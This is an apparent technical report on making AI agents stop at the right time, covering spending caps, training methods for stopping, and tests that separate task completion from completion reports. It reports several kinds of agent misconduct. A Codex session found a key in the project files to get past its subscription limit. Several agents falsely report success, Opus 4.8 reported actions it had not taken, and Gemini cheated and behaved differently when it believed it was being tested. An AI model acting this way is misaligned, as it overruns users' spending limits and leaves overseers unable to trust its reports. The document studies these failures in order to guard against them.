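A repeated-action detector records recent actions and their results, and ends the run after a set number of matches. It needs to compare results as well as actions, because an agent that reruns the tests after every edit has good reason to repeat that action. Small variations between actions can defeat the detector. One that looks for identical actions would rarely have found a match in Pihlakas and Kuriakose's trial where the model kept raising its consumption by 5 units.

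A progress monitor tracks something that should improve as the work advances, such as the number of passing tests, and ends the run if it hasn't improved for a while. It would stop the model that kept consuming more, because the reward was falling. But it could also end a redesign that produces nothing usable until its last step. The measure should come from the harness's records, not the agent's reports.

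Combining several limits covers more than any single limit, but only if they apply to everything the agent starts. Waxell, a software vendor, points out that a limit on calls to a model provider would not have reduced the DN42 bill, because the agent ran it up by renting servers through its tools. Ending the agent's loop wouldn't have been enough either, because rented servers keep running and adding to the bill until something shuts them down.

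Subagents need limits on how many are open at once and on the total resources they use. In the forum post *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a Codex user shares settings that tell subagents not to start others and allow at most two to be open at once. The first is only an instruction, which an agent might ignore. The harness can enforce the second, but subagents running two at a time could still work through 826 tasks, given enough time.

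Restarting the program must not reset the count. Another forum post, *GPT-5.6*, reports a Codex session that made 25,000 calls and produced nothing, and suggests that the software around the model was stuck in a loop of restarts. If so, the agent could not have ended the loop by its own judgement, and neither could a counter that reset at each restart.

### Alerts and accounts that refill

A limit works as a cap only if it blocks the next action. With only an alert, spending continues until someone responds. The accounting agent spent at least $830 a minute on average, so if someone had taken 15 minutes to respond to an alert, the agent would have spent about another $12,500.

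Alerts about cloud spending can be slower still. According to InfoQ, Amazon's billing data can lag up to 24 hours behind actual use, and its budget tool relies on the same data. Even a budget that triggers automatic action may therefore respond after the money is spent. Amazon's activity log records new servers within minutes, so alerts based on that log arrive much sooner. Barring the agent's account from renting large servers is better still, and would have blocked the DN42 agent's first mistake before it cost anything.

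A prepaid balance works as a cap only if it can run out. In the forum post *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a user describes a Codex session that reached its subscription limit and then wrote scripts to call OpenAI's paid service directly, using a key it found in the project's files. The account's balance was refilled automatically from the user's card three times. The month's bill came to $812.47, although the user had set a $600 spending limit.

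Even an enforced spending cap can be exceeded when several agents share it. Suppose a budget of $100 has $5 left, and ten agents check it at the same moment before each making a $3 call. All ten see enough money, so they all make their calls, and total spending reaches $125. The harness can prevent this by setting aside the highest possible price of each call before allowing it, and returning whatever the call doesn't use. With $5 left, it would allow one $3 call and refuse the others.

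### Setting a cap from past runs

A cap that is too low ends runs that would have succeeded, so a designer should base the cap on how long successful runs take. Suppose a designer has records of 1,000 repair runs and divides each run into blocks of 20 steps. Each success is worth $50, and each block costs $5, even if the agent finishes partway through the block.

| Steps | Runs still going at the start | Successes in this block | Expected return per run | Return minus the $5 cost |
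|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 1,000 | 600 | $30.00 | $25.00 |
| 21–40 | 400 | 150 | $18.75 | $13.75 |
| 41–60 | 250 | 20 | $4.00 | −$1.00 |

The expected return is the share of remaining runs that succeed in the block, multiplied by $50. In the second block, for example, 150 of the 400 remaining runs succeed, which gives 0.375 × $50 = $18.75. A block is worth its cost if more than 10% of the remaining runs succeed in it. Only 8% succeed in the third block, so the cap should be 40 steps.

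The calculation excludes the 600 runs that have already succeeded, because the cap no longer affects them. Dividing the 20 late successes by all 1,000 runs would make the third block appear to return only $1 per run. The same mistake would make the second block appear to return $7.50 instead of $18.75. Because each block costs $10, the designer would then set the cap too low.

On average, a run is worth $25.00 with a cap of 20 steps, $30.50 with a cap of 40 and $30.25 with a cap of 60. A moderate error in setting the cap therefore does little harm. That helps, because 250 runs are too few to tell a success rate of 8% from one of 10% with any confidence. Without a cap, the average run would lose almost $24 if the last 230 runs could never succeed and each went on to 1,000 steps.

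The designer also needs to know what happens beyond the point where returns first fall below costs. Suppose 60 of the 230 runs still unfinished at step 60 would succeed by step 80. The third and fourth blocks together would then produce 80 successes worth $4,000 and cost $2,400, so the cap should be at least 80 steps. Records from runs capped at 60 steps would not show this, so the designer should give a few runs a much higher cap. The designer should also repeat the calculation when the agent's model changes.

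Only successes that a verifier confirmed should count, and the old runs should have had the same instructions as the new ones. If the agent now sees its limit and the earlier agents didn't, it may wait until the deadline to stop, as the search agents did.

### One cap for easy and hard tasks

An average over all tasks can hide large differences between them. Here are the same 1,000 runs, split into easy and hard repairs:

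| Repairs | Runs | Successes by step 20 | Steps 21–40 | Steps 41–60 | Best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 700 | 560 | 7 of 140 | 0 of 133 | 20 steps |
| Hard | 300 | 40 | 143 of 260 | 20 of 117 | 60 steps |

An easy repair that hasn't worked by step 20 has probably gone wrong in some way that more steps won't fix. Only 5% of these runs succeed in the second block, for a return of $2.50. For hard repairs, even the third block is worthwhile, because 17% of the remaining runs succeed and the return is about $8.50. The shared cap of 40 steps is therefore too high for easy repairs, 140 of which get a second block that is not worth its cost, and too low for hard repairs, 117 of which are stopped too soon.

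Separate caps raise the average value of a run from $30.50 to about $31.27. The gain is small here because most successful repairs of both kinds finish within 40 steps. It would be much larger for a kind of task that always takes at least 50 steps. With a cap of 40, every run of that kind would fail after costing $10, and the tasks would look impossible in the records.

To use separate caps, the harness has to sort tasks by something it can observe before the run, such as the number of files involved or how long similar repairs took. The sorting will sometimes be wrong, because a fault that looks trivial can have a deep cause. The harness can correct some of these mistakes by giving every repair 20 steps and then extending only the runs with recorded progress, such as a failing test that now passes. The extensions also need a total limit, because an agent that makes one small improvement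 in each could otherwise continue indefinitely.

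## Training a model to stop at the right time

A cap ends a run at a preset limit. It would be better if the agent could judge from the run so far when to stop. Written instructions rarely achieved this in the search study, so some researchers train models to do it. They use fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model to imitate examples, or reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training reinforces the behaviour that earned the most reward.

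### What the model has to learn from

A model can't learn much about when to stop from the record of one successful run. If an agent submitted a repair at step 30, the record doesn't show whether the version at step 20 would also have passed. The trainer needs to know how good the result would have been at each point where the agent could have stopped.

A trainer can cut a model's written reasoning at some point, make the model answer immediately and grade the answer. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this method with six open-weight models on 963 problems in mathematics, science and programming. Each model reasoned through each problem 16 times. The researchers cut each attempt about every 256 tokens and collected 16 answers at each cut. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning came after accuracy first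 reached its peak, and accuracy at the end of the full reasoning was 9 percentage points below that peak.

The 9 points probably overstate the harm because of the winner's curse: the peak is the highest of about 32 noisy estimates. If the true chance of a correct answer were 50% at every cut, the measured peak would still be around 75%. The distortion is smaller on problems that a model almost always or almost never gets right.

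This is harder for an agent that acts. To grade a repair at step 20, the trainer has to restore the files as they were at that step and run the tests, as Cim and colleagues did. But the trainer can't replay a run in which the agent emailed a customer.

The trainer also has to set a penalty for continuing, measured in the same units as the value of the result. The training examples should include histories that look alike but require different decisions. Otherwise, if most long conversations in the data end in "stop", the model may learn to stop whenever a conversation gets long.

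### CaRT and its paired histories

*CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025), short for "Counterfactuals and Reasoning for Termination", focuses on this last requirement. Its main task is a medical interview in which one model plays a doctor asking questions and another plays the patient. After each answer, a third model decides whether there is enough information for a diagnosis. If it stops the interview, a separate model makes the diagnosis, so the third model affects the result only by choosing when to stop.

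The researchers trained this third model in six steps:

1. They cut each training conversation after every answer, had a model diagnose the patient 50 times from that much information, and recorded how often it was right.
2. They looked for decisive answers, which raised this success rate by at least 50 percentage points.
3. They had GPT-4o replace the decisive question with a different one, and repeated this until the success rate was below 30%.
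4. They labelled the original conversation "stop" and the altered one "continue".
5. They gave GPT-4o each conversation with its label and had it write an explanation for that decision.
6. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to produce the explanation and then the decision.

Suppose the patient has chest pain and the correct diagnosis is a panic attack. In the original conversation, the patient's answer to the eighth question reveals that the pain comes with sudden bursts of intense fear. In the altered one, the eighth question is about diabetes in the family. The two conversations are equally long and have the same first seven questions, so the model can tell them apart only by the last exchange.

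The researchers compared CaRT with the untrained model and with the same model fine-tuned on an equal number of randomly chosen examples. They also compared each model with a fixed rule with the same average number of questions, because a model can raise its success rate just by asking more. The untrained model and the one trained on random examples did about as well as their fixed rules, so they gained almost nothing from choosing when to stop. CaRT did better than its fixed rule and was the most likely to stop right after the decisive answer. In the charted sample conversations, the model trained on random examples became more likely to stop as the conversation grew longer, whatever the patient said, while models trained on the pairs became much more likely to stop when a decisive answer arrived.

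On skin conditions, which the training did not include, CaRT still beat its fixed rule, but by a smaller margin. The other two models did worse than their fixed rules.

In the mathematical version, the model decides when to stop reasoning and answer. Changing a single step rarely affected the result, so the researchers used an earlier point in the same reasoning as the "continue" example. Unlike the medical pairs, these pairs differ in length, so they don't rule out length as a cue. CaRT still got more answers right with fewer tokens than the baselines on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems.

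Most of CaRT's advantage in the medical task came from the pairs, and the explanations added less. But on 102 new conversations, the model trained on pairs alone made the right decision 84.9% of the time, compared with 66.3% for the model also trained on explanations. The researchers suspect that the pairs-only model had overfitted to this kind of pair. As evidence, they trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state, and it did better with the model trained on explanations. However, they tested the classifier on only about 30 conversations, so the difference could be chance.

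CaRT's formal objective effectively penalizes each question by giving less credit to later diagnoses, but CaRT's labels depend only on success rates. When the researchers added reinforcement learning with a reward that also didn't penalize questions, the conversations got longer. A developer who needs to limit questions would need to include that penalty in the labels.

Liu and Gottron's *Optimal Termination in LLM-Based Decision Support* describes the same method for Carnegie Mellon University, where the CaRT researchers work. It expands CaRT differently, as "Categorical Rational Termination", and suggests uses in public health, but reports no new results.

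### Charging for reasoning

The most direct way to include cost is to subtract it from the reward. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, based such a reward on the value of computation:

$$R = \log P(y \mid x, z) - \log P(y \mid x) - \gamma\,\ell(z)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ the correct answer and $z$ the reasoning. The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. The last term is the number of tokens in the reasoning, $\ell(z)$, times a penalty per token, $\gamma$.

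Suppose the penalty is 0.005 per token. If 100 tokens of reasoning raise the probability from 20% to 80%, the reward is 1.39 − 0.50 = 0.89. If 300 tokens raise it to 90%, the reward is 1.50 − 1.50 = 0. The model therefore learns to prefer the shorter reasoning, even though the answer is slightly less certain.

In each round of training, the model wrote four pieces of reasoning per question, and the researchers fine-tuned it on those with above-average rewards. Llama-3.1-8B trained this way used 32% fewer tokens than when trained with an older method that rewarded only correct answers, and its accuracy was about the same. It also wrote less reasoning for easy questions.

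This reward scores each piece of reasoning as a whole, whereas *OS-Pruner* (Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues, 2026) scores every possible stopping point. It leaves the reasoning model unchanged and trains a small add-on that reads the model's internal state after each paragraph and gives a probability of stopping. The reward for stopping is 1 if the answer at that point is correct and 0 if it isn't, minus a penalty for every token so far. With a penalty of 0.00001 per token, another 1,000 tokens are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than one percentage point. On mathematics problems, the add-on shortened the reasoning by 20 to 60% with little loss of accuracy. It also helped a model that other researchers had already trained to be brief.

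Many other methods estimate the probability that the current answer is correct and stop when it passes a fixed threshold. Ehab and colleagues prove that this can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy, even if the estimates are perfect. Suppose two half-finished repairs are each 60% likely to be correct. Another 2,000 tokens would raise the first to 95%, but no further work would improve the second. At the same penalty per token, those tokens subtract 2 points, so the agent should continue the first repair for a net gain of 33 points and stop work on the second. A fixed threshold would either stop both or continue both, because their current probabilities are equal.

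*Scores Are Not Decisions* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained directly on this comparison, which decides how many tools to give an agent before the agent starts a task. The training label is the difference between the value of stopping now and the value of the best way to continue. Its sign shows which choice is right, and its size shows how much the wrong choice would lose, so training concentrates on the mistakes that lose the most. In live customer-service tests, agents given an average of 4.4 of the seven available lookup tools succeeded on 67% of tasks, compared with 58% for agents given all seven, though this difference could be due to chance. Because the system decides before any tool runs, it can't respond to results as they arrive.

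All these methods need a correct answer or a list of the necessary tools during training. Other methods use the model's own conclusion as the target. *TERMINATOR* (2026) trains on the point in the reasoning where the model's final answer first appears. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026) learns when an agent's partial reasoning leads to the same action the agent would choose after reasoning in full. A developer can use such targets on tasks that are hard to grade, but the model learns to reach the same conclusions sooner, including the wrong ones.

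The right stopping point also depends on the price of tokens. *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026) therefore splits training into two parts. The model first learns to predict outcomes without reference to price, then uses those predictions to learn when to stop at a given price. If tokens become cheaper, a developer has to repeat only the second part.

### When the price is wrong

Suppose a login repair is worth $100, each step costs $1, and training can teach an agent to work for 10, 40 or 200 steps.

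| Steps | Chance of success | Real value | Reward if steps are free | Reward if each step costs $2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | $30 | $40 | $20 |
| 40 | 80% | $40 | $80 | $0 |
| 200 | 81% | −$119 | $81 | −$319 |

The agent should learn to work for 40 steps. It learns to work for 200 if the reward counts only success, because the extra 160 steps add $1 to the reward. If the reward subtracts twice the real cost of the steps, the agent learns to stop after ten and succeeds half as often.

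Researchers have seen both problems in practice. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that simply adding a length penalty to a reward for correct answers often lowers performance, partly because the penalty doesn't match the problem's difficulty. In *DLER* (2025), a model that could write up to 4,000 tokens settled at about 2,000. Hard problems often earned no reward, so training concentrated on easy problems that the model could solve briefly. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) addresses this by weakening the penalty on correct answers to problems the model seldom solves.

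Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) found in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* that unnecessary tool use grew during training that rewarded only correct answers. When training also rewarded efficiency, tool use fell by 66.7% in a smaller model and 60.7% in a larger one, without a loss of accuracy. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) similarly penalizes each tool call that a judge model labels unnecessary.

But a reward for success alone doesn't always make agents take more steps than they need. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning on questions about images drove tool use towards zero while accuracy improved. *ToolVision* (2026) also describes rewards for correct answers as discouraging models from exploring tools. A reward that ignores the number of steps gives an agent no reason to save them, but also no reason to add them unless they raise the chance of success. If a model's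 early attempts to use a tool mostly fail, training may teach it to stop trying. Adding a bonus for tool use isn't a good remedy. In *Diversity Over Frequency*, one such bonus sharply increased tool use but improved accuracy only modestly.

Even the right price can't correct for a grader that rewards work for looking finished.

### Short training runs and unused budgets

A limit on the length of training runs can also teach an agent when to stop. Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking vs. Doing*, trained web-browsing agents to imitate their own successful runs. With a limit of five steps, the agent learned quickly, but it often stopped too early in tests that allowed many more steps, because every success in its training data had ended by the fifth step.

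A high limit caused a different problem. Agents with a limit of 20 steps sometimes succeeded after clicking on random links, and at first they learned to repeat the random clicks. The researchers therefore tried raising the limit from 10 to 30 during training, so that the agent learned direct routes first and longer searches later. These are the results on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on real websites:

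| Training | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 55.8% |
| Limit of 10 steps throughout | 59.1% |
| Limit of 30 steps throughout | 45.2% |
| Limit rising from 10 to 30 | 64.8% |

With the ten-step limit, runs got shorter throughout training, although the reward didn't penalize extra steps. The limit probably acted as an indirect penalty, since unfinished runs received no reward. The rising limit didn't give the best results everywhere. On GitHub tasks, agents trained with it solved 45%, compared with 71% for the ten-step limit, and the researchers saw agents leave the site to search elsewhere when its own menus would have worked.

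Agents may also leave much of a generous budget unused. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro difficult questions to research on the web. When they raised its budget from 30 searches to 100, the average number it made rose only from 13.8 to 14.2. With a budget of 50, it reached the limit on 0.8% of questions. It usually stopped without a correct answer, getting only 12.6% of the questions right even with the largest budget. A more elaborate harness, which planned around the budget, checked answers and used the remaining budget for new attempts, raised this to 24.6%.

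Showing the agent its remaining budget after every tool call also helped, without any training. With a budget of 50 calls, it raised Gemini 3 Flash's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, from 36.8% to 55.4%. The agents averaged about 46 calls with or without the display, so it probably helped them finish before the harness cut them off. In the search study, however, a countdown led small models to wait for their last action before answering.

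In *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026), agents had up to six hours to design a circuit. At the lowest reasoning-effort setting, in every run that was still failing after six hours, the agent had last changed the circuit within the first hour. At the highest setting, the success rate rose by another 10 percentage points after the second hour.

An agent shouldn't keep acting just because it has steps left in its budget. In *UltraHorizon* (2025), the model GLM-4.5 explored simulated environments with limits of 25 to 150 steps. In one environment, its average score peaked at 7.30 with a limit of 125 steps and fell to 6.56 with 150. In another, it did best with a limit of 25. Training should therefore reward what extra steps achieve rather than how many the agent takes.

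### Learned stopping or a rule in the harness

Unlike a fixed cap, a learned rule can respond to each run. Guan and colleagues measured accuracy after cutting reasoning off at different points, then calculated how few tokens a rule with access to those measurements would need to match the accuracy of full reasoning. It would need 14.2% of the tokens if it chose a stopping point for each run, and 35.0% if it used one cap for all runs on the same question. These are best-case figures, and the published methods the researchers tested saved much less. A developer should therefore compare a learned rule with a well-chosen cap before paying to train it.

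On unfamiliar tasks, a learned stopping rule is less predictable than a cap, which may be set at the wrong number but whose behavior the developer knows exactly. CaRT's advantage shrank on skin conditions, which are still fairly close to its training data. Ehab and colleagues removed from their training data any reasoning that hadn't finished within 15,000 tokens, so their add-on had no examples of the longest runs, where a user most needs something to stop the model. Learned stopping is also largely untried for teams of agents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, found no system that trained the coordinating agent directly on when to stop. The systems relied on a step cap or an outside check instead.

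Developers can also find out why a run ended more easily when a harness rule stopped it than when a trained model did. The log can record that the agent reached 40 steps, or that five results in a row were useless. The add-on in *OS-Pruner* gives only a probability. A model trained with CaRT gives a reason in words, but it learned from explanations that GPT-4o wrote after the researchers had set the labels. It may have learned to write plausible justifications that have little to do with how it decides. A developer can check a stated reason by removing the patient's decisive answer from the conversation and seeing whether the model still stops.

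A developer can use both kinds of rule together. The learned rule can signal a stop at any time, a verifier can reject a false claim of success, and the cap ends the run if the learned rule never does. Combining them is simplest when the learned rule is a separate add-on, because the developer can switch it off or retrain it without changing how the agent does its work. If the model itself learned when to stop through reinforcement learning, changing that behavior means training the model again.

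## Testing whether an agent stops at the right time

Most benchmarks give an agent one score, the share of tasks it completed. If that score falls after a designer changes the stopping rule, the designer can't tell whether the agent got worse at the work or started quitting too early. To measure stopping separately from ability, an evaluator has to record whether the task was complete when each run ended and whether the agent reported that it was.

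### Completion and reporting

Suppose an agent attempts 200 repairs.

| | Agent reported completion | Agent did not |
|---|---|---|
| Task complete | 120 | 20 |
| Task incomplete | 30 | 30 |

- **The agent achieved the task in 70% of runs** (140 of 200). This measures ability. If it is too low, the designer should look first at the model, its tools and the time it gets.
- **The agent properly closed 60% of runs** (120 of 200), meaning that it finished the work and said so. The ten-point gap comes from 20 finished repairs that the agent didn't recognise or didn't report. Running the final check after every edit would catch many of them.
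- **20% of its completion reports were false** (30 of 150). This measures how far a user can trust a report, and the remedy is a verifier that checks the work before the harness accepts it.

An agent can improve one of these figures by making another worse. If it reported completion at the end of every run, it would properly close 70% of runs, but 30% of its reports would be false. If it kept its original reporting habits but could complete only 30% of its tasks, about 58% of its completion reports would be false. Evaluators should therefore publish all four counts.

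The right-hand column also mixes agents that reported failure with agents that the harness cut off before they could report anything. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. Its agents wrote programs to control a simulated two-armed robot, and each made 75 attempts.

| Outcome and report | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
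| Complete, reported success | 54 | 36 | 30 |
| Complete, reported failure | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Complete, no report | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Incomplete, reported success | 3 | 13 | 11 |
| Incomplete, reported failure | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Incomplete, no report | 3 | 11 | 18 |

About 5% of Astra's success reports were false, compared with 27% for Opus 5 in either harness. Every run in this table without a report ended at a limit on time or tool calls, so we don't know what the agent would have reported. Claude Sonnet 5 gave no report in 70 of its 75 attempts, so its record is nearly useless for judging its honesty.

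### VIGIL

*Done, But Not Sure* applies the same separation to agents that move around simulated houses. Its test, VIGIL, has 1,000 tasks of eight kinds. Some need a single skill, such as walking up to an object or telling whether a microwave is open, while others combine several, such as finding an object and then switching it on. At each step, the agent sees one picture from its own viewpoint and gets no confirmation that its last action worked, so it can't just repeat a success message. It has 5 to 40 steps, depending on the task, and must end the run with a report such as "success", "fail" or "open". A program compares the report with the true state of the simulated house.

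The researchers tested 20 models and analysed ten in detail. These four show how differently agents can fail:

| Model | Goals achieved (of 1,000) | Properly closed | Achieved, but no report | False reports of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 577 | 564 | 4 | 225 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 404 | 371 | 17 | 353 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 399 | 174 | 201 | 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 252 | 211 | 15 | 650 |

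Doubao and InternVL achieved almost the same number of goals, but Doubao's rate of correctly closing tasks was 19.7 percentage points higher. After reaching the goal, InternVL often kept moving around, usually until its steps ran out. When agents did close a task correctly, they took an average of one or two steps to do so after reaching the goal.

Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, had the opposite problem. The gap between its achieved and closed tasks was small only because it achieved few goals and reported success almost every time. Across the ten models, 65% to 88% of false success reports came when the agent had made no measurable progress, meaning it hadn't moved closer to the target or changed anything that mattered to the task.

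VIGIL can't separate misjudgement from a habit of reporting success. The researchers tested one other explanation, that agents fail to close tasks because they waste steps bumping into things. They told the agents when a path was blocked or an object was out of reach. Gemini's rate of achieving its goals then rose by 13.9 points, and its rate of closing tasks rose by 13.0. InternVL hit far fewer obstacles but still ended about two-thirds of its runs without a report, so trouble with moving doesn't explain the missing reports.

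Some failures may come from how a model words its answer. The small model RoboBrain2.5-4B got no credit on tasks that asked about an object's state because it answered "success" or "fail" instead of "open" or "closed". To distinguish misjudgement from habit, an evaluator could ask the agent whether the task is complete in a throwaway copy of the conversation, as in the search study.

### A test procedure

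The table lists five steps for testing a stopping rule. Each one exposes a rule that could otherwise score well.

| Step | Rule that looks good without it | What exposes the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Log the state of the world at every step | Always use the whole budget | The task was complete long before the end, or later work broke it |
| Replay runs from earlier stopping points | Always stop at step 30 | The best stopping point varies between runs, but the rule's doesn't |
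| Include tasks that can't be done | Always report success | Every success report on these tasks is false |
| Vary the budget | Stop on the last allowed step | The stopping point moves with the budget |
| Charge for cost as well as success | Run every check twice | Costs rise and successes don't |

#### Logging and replaying

Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, logged about 6,000 repair runs by eight open-weight models, then re-executed each run's commands without calling the model. They scored every version of the code with tests the agent never saw and added up the tokens used to that point. They could then work out what the agent would have submitted, and how many tokens it would have used, if it had stopped earlier.

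The log has to include all of the agent's work. At first, Yang and colleagues missed changes that an agent had staged (marked for saving in the version-control system), so some finished repairs looked empty. This lowered certain models' measured success rates by up to 7 points.

Replay can validly test only rules that end a run or choose an earlier version, because these rules don't affect the agent's inputs or actions before they take effect. A new instruction changes the run itself, so the evaluator needs new runs to test it. In replay, ending each run at the agent's first passing test saved 24 to 31% of the cost. When Yang and colleagues instead told the agent to submit once the relevant tests passed, new runs cost only 8.4% less.

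Where replay is valid, it needs far fewer tasks than separate runs do, because the evaluator compares two endings of the same run and most of the random variation cancels out. In one comparison, detecting a two-point change in success took 56 tasks with replay and 1,184 with separate runs.

An evaluator can score a stopping rule by how much less it earns than the best stopping point in hindsight. Suppose a repair is worth $100, each step costs $1, and the code in a recorded 40-step run is correct from step 20 on. Stopping at step 20 earns $80, the most possible. A rule that stops at step 35 earns $65, a shortfall of $15. A rule that stops at step 12, before the repair works, loses $12, a shortfall of $92. Feng and colleagues prove that the shortfall always equals the total loss from the rule's wrong decisions. Here the late rule made 15 wrong decisions that lost $1 each and the early rule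 made one that lost $92, so an evaluator who only counted wrong decisions would prefer the early rule despite its larger shortfall.

No real agent can time its stops as well as hindsight allows, but comparing the two shows where savings are possible. For the model Qwen3.6-27B in a simple harness, perfect timing would have cut the cost by about 75%. Roughly half of that saving would have come from stopping once the code was correct, and the other half from abandoning runs that never succeeded.

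A practical rule, which stopped once the tests had passed twice on the same code, saved 22.8% in a fresh set of runs and lowered success by 1.0 point. The data couldn't rule out a loss of more than two points. In a second harness the same rule lost 2.8 points, and Yang and colleagues explain the difference with a simple identity:

$$\text{change in success} = -\,r \times u \times \delta$$

Here $r$ is the share of runs the rule stops, $u$ is the share of those in which the agent would later have changed the code, and $\delta$ is the share of such changes that repair the code minus the share that break it. $\delta$ was similar in both harnesses, but $u$ was 10% in the first and 40% in the second. An evaluator can measure $r$ and $u$ for a new agent without hidden tests, but needs them to measure $\delta$. $\delta$ can be negative. After its tests passed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash made changes that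 broke the code more often than they repaired it, so stopping it early raised its success rate.

Replay is also a good way to expose a rule that always stops at the same step, provided the test includes both short and long tasks. If every repair takes 25 to 30 steps, always stopping at step 30 looks like good judgement. Yang and colleagues replayed runs with a cap at the 75th percentile of unrestricted run length. The cap cut cost by 13 to 21% but lowered success by 8 to 16 points. When the agent could submit its current code at the cap, success still fell by up to 4.3 points.

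The log can't show what would have happened if the agent had kept working. To measure premature stops, the evaluator has to resume some of the stopped runs and see whether further work succeeds. The message that resumes them should be neutral, because telling the agent that its repair is wrong gives it information it wouldn't normally have.

#### Impossible tasks and changing budgets

VIGIL contains only tasks that were checked to be solvable, so it can't test whether an agent gives up when it should. Paired tasks like those in *AGENTABSTAIN* can test this. In the personal-app tests that Advani analysed, two of the four agent designs always recorded "success" when they finished, whatever had happened, so their reports carried no information. Similarly, *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) reports that the rules that failed at deciding whether to act, search or ask tended to choose the same action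 every time. Agents that always do the same thing are therefore a useful baseline.

Varying the budget separates agents that respond to evidence from those that respond to a deadline, as it did in the search study. Evaluators can also mistake the effect of elapsed time for attention to evidence. Zhang and colleagues adopted their same-step comparison because their first measure did not separate the two. That measure compared stopping after four or five useless results with stopping after one or two, and a positive score was supposed to show attention to evidence. A simulated agent that ignored the results and became more likely to stop over time still scored +0.5.

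#### Charging for cost

*When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) shows that comparing a learned stopping rule only with never stopping early can be misleading. When models reasoned through questions, the paper's learned rule saved 22.7% of tokens on average, but a single fixed limit saved 20.5%. The gap also varied widely between question sets. With one model, the learned rule saved 17.0 percentage points more than the fixed limit on arithmetic problems but 14.3 points less on a set of multiple-choice questions.

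Accounting for cost can also change how whole agents rank. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the most expensive model offered one of the best trade-offs between accuracy and cost on only one of nine benchmarks.

### What these tests can miss

#### Tasks without a checkable end state

To fill in the completion-by-report table, evaluators must know whether each task was complete. For an essay or an open-ended review, they often ask a model to judge, but the same confident message that would fool a user can fool the model. Advani asked five models to pick out false success reports in customer-service conversations. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. No model scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. A simple program that learned which words and phrases accompany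 false reports scored 0.83 on new tasks, but it had to be trained on tasks with known outcomes.

Evaluators can still check parts of such tasks, for example by using tool records to count the files an agent read. For drafts, they can show people two versions from the same run without saying which came later. If readers don't prefer the later version, the extra rounds of revision probably weren't worth doing.

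#### Users with different costs

Whether a stopping rule is worth using depends partly on how much the user values a success. Suppose an average repair run costs $2, and a rule cuts that by 22.8%, or about 46 cents, but loses one successful repair per 100 runs. After accounting for the lost repairs, a user who values a repair at $20 gains about 26 cents per run, while one who values it at $100 loses about 54 cents. Yang and colleagues therefore report cost and success separately, so readers can apply their own prices. They count only token costs, so a user who cares mainly about waiting time would need other measurements.

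The choice between a learned rule and a fixed limit can also depend on how many correct answers the user is willing to lose, as it did in 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task that Dong and colleagues tested. Rules tuned on one task lost more correct answers than permitted on another in 18 of 44 cases, so a good result on a benchmark doesn't guarantee the same result on a user's own work.

#### Agents that behave differently in tests

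Short or artificial tests may understate how often agents make false reports. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, made simulated safety tests harder to distinguish from real use. The more realistic tests were also longer, which gave Claude Opus 4.8 more room to misreport, and it did so more, including by reporting actions it hadn't performed. Even the improved tests weren't very convincing. When Opus 4.8 compared one with a real conversation, it judged the test more realistic only 7% of the time, up from 2% before the improvements.

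The bias can also go the other way. In Google DeepMind's *models may behave worse when eval aware*, Gemini behaved better when it thought it was in a safety test, but worse when it thought it was in a puzzle or a simulation. In one task, it had 15 guesses at a secret number, with unreliable hints, and was told not to cheat. Even when the instructions said it could give up, Gemini often looked up the answer or found another way around the rules. Impossible tasks could easily lead to the same behavior, since an agent may assume that every task an evaluator sets has a solution.

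Other evidence is mixed, as *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents that said they suspected a test deceived others about as often as agents that didn't. Because only 41 agents voiced this suspicion, the result rules out only a large effect of suspicion on deception.

An evaluator who doesn't know which way a test is biased should fill in the same table for a random sample of real runs, checking each outcome by hand if necessary.
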